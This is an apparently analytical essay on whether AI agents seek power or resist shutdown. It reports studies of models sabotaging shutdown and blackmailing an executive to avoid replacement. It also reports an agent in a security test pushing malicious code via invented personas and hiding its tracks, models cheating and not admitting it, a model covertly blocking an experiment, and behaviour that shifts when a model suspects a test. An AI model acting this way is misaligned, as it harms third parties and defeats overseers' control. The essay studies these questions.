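Suppose an agent assigned to sort files disables its off switch. It may have done so because it couldn't finish sorting otherwise. It may have imitated the many stories in its training text about machines that resist being shut down. Or training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks despite obstacles, leaving it with a habit of overcoming them even when that is useless. Instrumental convergence predicts more broadly that, for many unrelated goals, an agent will protect itself or gather resources when this helps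 and mostly won't when it doesn't, so a test with one goal can't confirm it.

### Shutdown and replacement tests in 2025

In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down if the model requested another problem. Palisade instructed the models to allow the shutdown, but OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged it in 12 runs out of 100, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1.

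Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were unclear, because the model was supposed to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told models that allowing shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared.

This is good evidence that those models did not value survival for its own sake, since a clearer instruction doesn't make shutdown any less final. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. An agent that wants to finish the problems has a reason to avoid shutdown, but that reason disappears if its goal is to finish them unless someone shuts it down. The new wording changed the models' goal, and their behaviour changed much as we would expect from Bostrom's argument.

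Palisade later tested more models and found that some still interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, 2025). In the most extreme case, a model sabotaged the shutdown in 97% of runs. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Moving the instruction doesn't change how useful it is for a model to stay on, so part of the behaviour probably comes from how training taught the models to handle instructions.

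Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs when the replacement would have had a different goal. Blackmail served the model's assigned goal in that case, but some models also blackmailed the executive when the replacement would have had the same goal.

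An agent that cares only about its goal has little reason to resist a successor with the same goal, which is the exception Bostrom made for exact copies. Either these models gave some weight to survival itself or they were following a familiar plot, which the affair and the deadline make fairly obvious. Training can also change this behaviour a great deal. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

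### A security test on the live internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten runs. One was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records.

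In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

This looks a lot like the reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom described. No tester had listed the maintainer as part of the challenge, and the agent found this route by itself. It acquired accounts and tried to gain influence over a stranger, apparently only because doing so might help it find the data. UK AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, but other agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

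The incident is much weaker evidence about agents with other goals. Agents in a hacking challenge are already trying to gain access to computers, so accessing the wrong ones is much closer to their assigned task than it would be for an agent translating a novel. The agents also didn't interfere with AISI's own systems or try to break out of their test environment, though an agent with a general drive to survive might well have done so.

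One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The agents were therefore changing the environment for later agents, so the nine runs are not independent evidence about Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four occurred in security tests that the same outside partner had built, and the models' instructions wrongly said that they had no internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no other case as severe.

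This pattern suggests that the tendency is tied more to hacking tasks than to pursuing goals in general. However, the search started from signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that resisted shutdown or took extra computing time on its own machine. Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so we can't infer a rate of misbehaviour from four cases in 481 million.

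### Replaying the attack with better information

In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had exceeded its limits. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the incident with simulated tools so that the model's actions could not affect anyone. The researchers took a summary of the model's work just before the attack, added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue. They ran 25 trials with each of nine versions of the summary.

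Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 statements in the summary. In separate trials, the researchers asked it about the situation instead of letting it continue. With about four statements in the summary, it was already more likely than not to say that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task.

When the researchers added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 trials. As in the 2025 shutdown tests, the behaviour depended heavily on how clearly the instructions ruled it out, but here a clear prohibition didn't eliminate it.

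Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the testers had invented the maintainer, although many human developers use such tools. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and therefore that the attack was acceptable. They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They admit that their evidence is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

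A separate AISI study also fits this suggestion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five leading models on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

Even if training rewards produced this conduct, instrumental convergence could still be part of the explanation. Training that rewards results may teach an agent to look for whatever means will produce them, including power. Researchers could distinguish this from a fixed habit by observing what the agent does when those means stop being useful. An agent that is working out what would help should stop using them, while one that has learned a habit may carry on.

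### The same scenarios with different models

AISI also built 100 simulated security challenges and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main obstacle cited in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
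| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The eight models attempted attacks at widely different rates, even though all faced the same kinds of environment with the same assigned goals. Mythos 5 attempted an attack in three runs out of five, while its close relative Mythos 5.1 did so in one run out of 300. This suggests that environment and goals alone don't determine how strongly a model tends to seek forbidden access. Paliskara and colleagues found a similarly wide spread between models in how often agents took over other users' jobs.

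A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that the access was useful to every model, and that the models differed in what else they valued or in what they could do. In Carlsmith's formula, the value of success could be the same for all eight models while their chance of success and their dislike of the necessary steps varied. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the environment much less useful for predicting what an agent will do. Someone who knew everything about the 100 scenarios but nothing about the models could not have predicted whether a model's rate would be 60% or 0.3%.

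The reasons in the last column suggest that equal rates can have different causes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's reasons were mostly practical barriers, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. OpenAI's later models did have higher rates. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

Models can also act against the assigned task. Lynch and colleagues placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove features linked to introspection from another version of a model. The agent running the experiment had already objected to it on welfare grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked or altered the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly, but all of them sometimes intervened openly.

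Here the agent's conduct would not have helped with its assigned task, so the explanation that fits the hacking incident doesn't fit this one. The conduct is closer to protecting a system's values from change, which is one of Bostrom's five aims. But the agent's files contained a history of objections, and it may simply have kept acting in line with that history.

Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and tuned this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a model with a low rate might fail in a slightly different version. A model that never acted covertly in its 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. Gemini's 11 in 20 is well above this, so at least that difference is unlikely to be chance. In tests published in April 2026, UK AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research.

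### When a model suspects a test

Some of these differences might exist only in tests. A model can suspect that its surroundings are fake or that someone is checking whether it behaves well, and these two suspicions can shift the results in opposite directions.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret. The attacks were outside its instructions, but it may not have believed that they could hurt anyone, in which case the test overstates what it would do to real people.

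A model may hold back when it thinks it is being tested, so tests may understate the danger. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test. In the eight-model study, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

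The effect could be large. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of runs and never attacks in those runs. If it attacks in 1% of all runs, it attacks in 20% of the runs where it suspects nothing. A second model that never suspects a test and also attacks in 1% of runs would get the same result but be far safer outside the laboratory. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the newer Claude models' lower rates to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

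Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. That is too few runs to show an effect in either direction. The comparison also can't show what suspicion causes, because whatever makes a model suspicious in a run might also affect its behaviour directly.

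This problem affects the July incident less because the internet and the maintainer were real. Even so, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", and AISI could not determine exactly when the model understood that its actions had real effects.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test of convergence would vary the goal and hold the environment fixed. Researchers could choose 40 unrelated tasks, such as translating a novel, scheduling hospital shifts and cataloguing plants. Every agent would get the same computer and the same opportunities to delay its shutdown or use computing time without permission. The instructions about shutdown and permissions would be equally clear in every run.

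Each task would come in two versions. In one, staying on or having more computing time would help the agent do the job. In the other, neither would make a difference, because the job was already finished or an equally good successor would complete it. The researchers could then vary the wording and the model's training separately.

| What the researchers change | If the agent is serving its goal | If it is imitating text | If it is following a trained habit |
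|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on or having more resources no longer helps | Misconduct falls sharply | Little change | Little change |
| The files no longer resemble a story about a rogue AI | Little change | Misconduct falls sharply | Little change |
| The model had no training that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost | Little change if it can still plan as well | Little change | Misconduct falls sharply |

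If convergence holds, the sharp fall in the first row should appear for most of the 40 tasks. If the fall appeared only for tasks that resemble hacking, the agents would be serving their goals, but the result would not generalize to other goals. Real models may well show a mixture, and the experiment could measure how much each change matters.

The number of different goals matters more here than the number of runs. Suppose, for 32 of the 40 tasks, agents seek power more often when it is useful. If the tasks are a fair sample of the work people give AI agents, the same is probably true of between about 65% and 90% of that work. Thousands more runs on one task would hardly narrow this range. The eight-model study had 3,100 runs, but all involved security challenges.

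Because models may suspect they are being tested, researchers could build the scenarios from records of ordinary work and add obvious signs of a test to a random half of the runs. Comparing the two halves would show how those signs affect behavior, but not how a model behaves when it suspects nothing. To learn that, researchers would also need to observe agents doing real work, with safeguards that prevent harm.

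They would also have to decide what counts as seeking power. A fixed list of forbidden actions would miss anything nobody had anticipated, and the testers in July had not anticipated the maintainer. Recording results would be better, such as whether the agent was still running after its deadline and how much computing time it held beyond its allowance.

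## How much should a theorem about a small model change our expectations?

Until researchers run tests like these, the case for convergence will rest partly on the theorems. The proofs are not much in doubt, but it is harder to judge what a proof about eight states, or about the rooms of a video game, implies about an AI system running in a data centre.

### Possibility, mechanism and prediction

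Economists have the same difficulty with their models. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) discusses a board game that Thomas Schelling devised to study racial segregation. Dimes and pennies occupy some of the 64 squares of a board. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least one-third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Sharply separated districts usually form, even though the rule allows every coin to stay in a local minority.

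A model like this has at least three uses. It can show that something is possible, in this case that even mild preferences can produce sharp segregation. It can expose a mechanism, in this case that each move changes the neighbourhood of other coins, which may then move too. It can also support a prediction about a real city, but only if we know that people there have such preferences and that nothing overrides them.

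The power-seeking theorems work well as demonstrations of possibility. They show that a machine need not fear death or have a built-in survival instinct to resist shutdown, because their agents avoid shutdown to pursue goals that needn't mention survival. Omohundro's example of a chess robot had already shown this for one goal, and the proofs show that such goals are not rare exceptions in the models.

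The theorems also expose a mechanism, the swap argument. Sugden describes how theorists strip a model down to find out which assumptions its result depends on. Turner and Tadepalli did this when they replaced optimality with retargetability.

Prediction is much harder. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that because most agent goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". In Sugden's scheme, such a prediction requires both that a cause produces the effect in the model and that the same cause operates in the real world. The theorems establish only the first. To establish the second, we need to know how training selects goals and whether an AI system pursues them in roughly the way the model assumes. Thorstad argues that the missing assumptions probably concern a system's architecture, its capacity for learning and its training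 environment. The wide differences between AI models in UK AISI's tests suggest that such details matter a great deal.

### When several false models agree

Population biologists rarely have a theory complete enough to show which simplifications are harmless. In 1966, one of them, Richard Levins, proposed treating one problem with several models that make different false assumptions. If the models all lead to a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and the method is known as robustness analysis.

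*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) illustrates the method with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the average number of prey is proportional to the predators' death rate, and the average number of predators is proportional to the prey's growth rate. Suppose there are 500 prey and 100 predators on average, and a pesticide cuts the prey's growth rate by 20% and raises the predators' death rate by 40%. The average number of predators falls to 80, but the average number of prey rises to 700, even though the pesticide harms them too.

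The simple model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever, but only because it leaves out crowding. If we add crossing-out pressure from crowding, so that the habitat can support at most 1,000 prey, the endless cycles disappear. The pesticide's benefit to the prey is more robust. With crowding, the pesticide still raises the average number of prey from 500 to 700 and lowers the average number of predators from 50 to 24. Weisberg reports that the relative increase in prey also survives when we limit how much predators can eat.

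Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that robustness analysis looks like confirmation without evidence. In Weisberg's account of their argument, a modeller either knows that all the models are false, knows that at least one is true, or knows neither. A conclusion shared by all the models is certain to be true only if at least one of them is true. But robustness analysis is meant for cases where all the models are false, and false models can agree on a false conclusion.

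Weisberg accepts the logic but thinks it misses the purpose of robustness analysis, which is to identify a conditional claim that, other things equal, a certain result will follow if a certain causal structure is present. Our confidence in this claim comes from earlier evidence that the mathematics can represent systems of that kind. To predict anything, we also need to know how common the structure is and how easily other causes can disrupt it.

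For shutdown, the conditional claim might be that most goals favour staying on if an agent can reliably bring about many more of the differences it cares about while running than after shutdown. This is plausible, but we already know several things that can disrupt it, including negative rewards and an overseer who inspects programs. The earlier evidence is also weaker than in ecology, because MDPs have proved useful for designing learning algorithms but have no comparable record of predicting what a deployed AI system will do when someone tries to switch it off.

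The existing theorems are not very independent either. According to Thorstad, power-seeking theorems generally build on the 2021 framework, with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model as the main exception. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality, Krakovna and Kramar exclude goals that training rules out, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't count goals. Tarsney's decision trees don't need states that repeat. These changes make the conclusion somewhat more robust. But all these works fix the possible outcomes in advance, leave out rivals who respond to the agent's plans, and give the agent a goal that nothing can alter. We can't infer from their agreement what would happen if those assumptions were false.

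Models can share an assumption, but it should be one we have reason to believe. In a passage that Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) quote, Levins asks for models with different simplifications "but with a common biological assumption". Among the assumptions of power-seeking theorems, we might have reason to believe that the agent acts on a goal, at least for some AI systems, but we clearly have no reason to believe that nobody can change that goal.

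Philosophers disagree about how much it matters when models with different assumptions reach the same result. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend replacing one set of unrealistic assumptions with another, because it can show that a result comes from the mechanism and not from the simplifications. Harris, in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, replies that their argument relies on a kind of probabilistic independence that models can't have. Even if Harris is right, a model that drops a doubtful assumption still answers the worry that the result depends on it, so Turner and Tadepalli's work is valuable to anyone who thought that the 2021 result depended on perfect optimisation.

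### Getting closer to a theorem's conditions

The real world can meet more of a theorem's conditions without coming closer to its conclusion. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this for the conditions for an efficient economy. If one condition can't hold, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. Economists call this the theory of the second best.

Suppose a factory makes a good at a cost of 2 per unit and sells 10 − p units at a price of p. Each unit also causes pollution that does 4 in harm to other people. A monopolist maximizes profit by charging 6 and selling 4 units, and the net benefit to society is 8. If competition pushes the price down to 2, sales rise to 8 units and the net benefit falls to 0. Competition is one of the conditions for efficiency, but here it makes society worse off because the monopoly had been limiting pollution by selling less.

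*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the same mathematics applies well beyond economics. The 2021 power-seeking theorems are a close parallel, since they assume both that the agent is optimal and that its surroundings don't respond to its program. The table applies this parallel to the overseer who grants computing power only to programs that would accept shutdown.

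| Agent | Overseer ignores the program | Overseer inspects the program |
|---|---|---|
| Learns which action has paid best so far | Resists | Resists, if it settles on anything |
| Follows the best overall policy | Resists | Accepts |

An agent resists shutdown when the world meets both conditions, and a learner may resist even when the world meets neither. But if the overseer inspects programs, making the agent optimal leads it to accept shutdown. In that case, a more capable agent better fits the theorem's assumption of optimality but is less likely to behave as the theorem concludes.

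When there is a constant risk of destruction, greater patience also reduces the agent's average gain per step from resisting shutdown. With a 1% risk per step, the average advantage per step of staying on is 92% of its risk-free size at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, 50% at γ = 0.99 and 9% at γ = 0.999. It falls to zero at γ = 1, the case that the 2021 result on shutdown covers.

Greater realism can still be useful. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* stresses that economists need to know the specifics of a market and how it relates to other markets before they can say whether a change will help. Likewise, someone extending a power-seeking theorem has to work out how its assumptions interact. The theory of the second best is also itself a theorem about a simplified model, and *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* describes it as useful for blackboard demonstrations but not for analysing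 public issues.

### Models as worlds that could exist

Sugden is more optimistic about small models, though not because of robustness. Trying Schelling's game on a grid of triangles or hexagons might convince us that the result holds on many boards, but that tells us only about other models. We still need a reason to think that real cities are similar to these models.

People already make inferences of this kind between real places. Someone who finds segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland. Sugden asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like the checkerboard's. If we can regard the checkerboard as a city that could exist, given what we know about how people behave, it can support an inference much as Baltimore does. *Sugden on Economic Models* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2018) questions Sugden's account of the inference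 but agrees that the model world and the real one must be significantly similar.

Sugden compares a credible model to a realistic novel, in which the events didn't happen but the characters behave as real people like them would. Sugden says the model's assumptions should fit with one another and with what we know about real causes. He objects to models that make people extremely rational in one respect and rather limited in another for no good reason, because this suggests that the modeller chose the assumptions to get a particular result.

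By this standard, Turner and Tadepalli's example from Montezuma's Revenge is fairly credible. The game exists, a designer could reward an agent for collecting items, and the agent can't collect most of them without leaving the first room. Krakovna and Kramar's agent is less credible, because it has learned its goal from limited experience yet knows exactly how an unfamiliar region works. The agent in the 2021 paper always acts perfectly, which is believable in a world of eight states but not in one too large for any computer to represent.

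Sugden's account still gives us a reason to take the result on shutdown seriously. A system could exist that has goals for outcomes in the world and can affect them only while it is running. This part of the argument would apply to such a system even if it resembled the eight-state diagram in no other respect.

### A Bayesian estimate

To put rough numbers on the inference, we'll call convergence strong if most of the goals that capable AI systems are likely to have would lead them to seek power in real conditions, and weak otherwise. A proved theorem is true whether convergence is strong or weak, so its truth alone can't favour either hypothesis. But before 2021, nobody knew whether researchers studying simple and natural models would find such a theorem, so finding one is evidence about which hypothesis is right.

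Suppose they would find one with probability 0.9 if convergence is strong and 0.6 if it is weak. Someone who starts at 50% should then move to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of 0.9 to 0.6. The same evidence moves a sceptic from 10% to about 14% and a believer from 90% to about 93%, so they will still disagree.

The figure of 0.6 is high because researchers who wanted to formalise Omohundro's argument could choose from many models, and representing shutdown as a single dead end makes the result easier to prove. To see how much this choice matters, suppose each model has a 70% chance of producing convergence if real-world convergence is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak, independently of the other models.

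| What the researchers did | Probability if strong | Probability if weak | A prior of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose one model in advance, and it showed convergence | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Tried up to five models until one showed convergence | 99.8% | 83% | 55% |
| Tried five models, and all showed convergence | 17% | 0.2% | 99% |

Turner and colleagues published examples in which their conclusions fail, so there is no reason to suspect them of hiding bad results. But any modeller drops unpromising ideas before writing them up, and readers can't tell how many. The 99% in the last row also depends on the five models being independent. If the later theorems mostly follow from the framework of the first, they add little evidence. For example, two follow-up theorems that each had a 95% chance of appearing if convergence is strong and a 90% chance if it is weak would raise the 60% only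 to about 63%.

A theorem would justify a larger change in our expectations if it would be unlikely to exist when convergence was weak. Suppose sceptics specified a model in advance, with rivals who adapt and overseers who can change the agent's goal. If the chance of a proof of convergence in that model were 50% under strong convergence and 5% under weak convergence, finding one would raise the probability of strong convergence from 60% to about 94%.

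The absence of such a proof is much weaker evidence. If the mathematics is so hard that the chance of finding a proof by now was only 20% under strong convergence and 10% under weak convergence, then not having found one lowers the probability of strong convergence from 60% to about 57%.

### Turner's change of mind

Turner now puts less weight on the theorems. In an early online exchange, a critic told him it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, because the best policy in a world like ours would be absurdly complex and require infinite computation. The critic compared such a policy to a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases. The critic added that we can be sure AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game StarCraft well, won't take over the world, even if we know almost nothing about the optimal way to play.

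Turner replied that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start if one then considers which real-world differences matter. He added that a theorem is useless for prediction if no real agent would find the optimal plan, such as a convoluted series of actions that would give it godlike powers. Avoiding shutdown is different, he argued, because people can easily see that staying on serves most goals better, so a superintelligent agent presumably can too.

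That reply still seems sound for an agent that already has a goal and plans how to achieve it. But Turner later wrote that the critic had been right, and that he had made "a serious error" by not listening, which had made his work much less influential. He had come to think that in this work he had confused the reward used in training with the trained agent's goal. In common training methods, reward determines how strongly each experience changes the network. That doesn't mean the network will try to maximise reward, just as a person trained with praise may not care only about praise.

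Turner also came to distrust counting arguments about training. For example, a neural network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. Almost every way of filling in the remaining answers would be wrong nearly everywhere, so if training picked one at random, the network would fail on new sums. But training strongly favours some solutions over others, so counting the possible solutions doesn't tell us which one it will find. Turner has since described the two main power-seeking papers as "irrelevant counting arguments".

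This goes further than his other remarks. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using an internal utility function, and about decision-makers that care about results such as how many diamonds they end up with. He thinks the 2022 paper with Tadepalli is more likely than the 2021 one to apply to realistic agents. He mainly doubts that ordinary training would produce a scheming system by accident, but he still worries that people will deliberately turn AI models into autonomous agents and give them large projects. The agents in UK AISI's hacking challenge are closer to such agents, so it is more plausible to assume that they pursue an outcome, though we still can't use the count to predict how far they will go.

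### The dispute over presentation

Ofer, who devised the unread blog, argued that the 2021 paper and some of the posts about it made the theorems seem more impressive than they were. According to Ofer, the theorems generally don't apply where chance plays a role, don't apply to choices the agent can reverse, and may not apply where the agent can move in cycles. To discover these limits for themselves, readers had to understand about 20 definitions, each building on others.

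Much of this was fair. Irregular randomness usually breaks exact symmetries, and the result linking POWER with optimal action needs a proper fork. The warning about cycles is easier to overstate, since the theorems still cover the eight-state example, where the right-hand room contains a cycle between R1 and R2. Turner corrected some of the presentation. He rewrote a post after finding that the relationship it described between seeking power and optimal action doesn't hold in general, and he later added disclaimers to the 2021 paper warning against confusing reward with an agent's goal.

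Another commenter observed that this kind of complaint is common in fields that borrow from pure mathematics, such as theoretical economics. A proof can lend authority to informal claims made alongside it. For example, a reader who remembers only that Turner and colleagues proved something about power could easily mistake the 2021 conjecture about resources for one of the proved results.

A researcher at DeepMind defended the work on practical grounds, saying that a formal paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, was a much better introduction for reinforcement-learning specialists than Omohundro's essay. The researcher had often recommended it to colleagues. The paper's persuasiveness is no evidence that its conclusion is true, and may even make readers too confident. But stating the concern in the specialists' own terms also let them check it. Thorstad could replace the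 shutdown state with Dreamland, and Ofer could add a blog to every state, because the 2021 paper specified exactly what its theorems counted.
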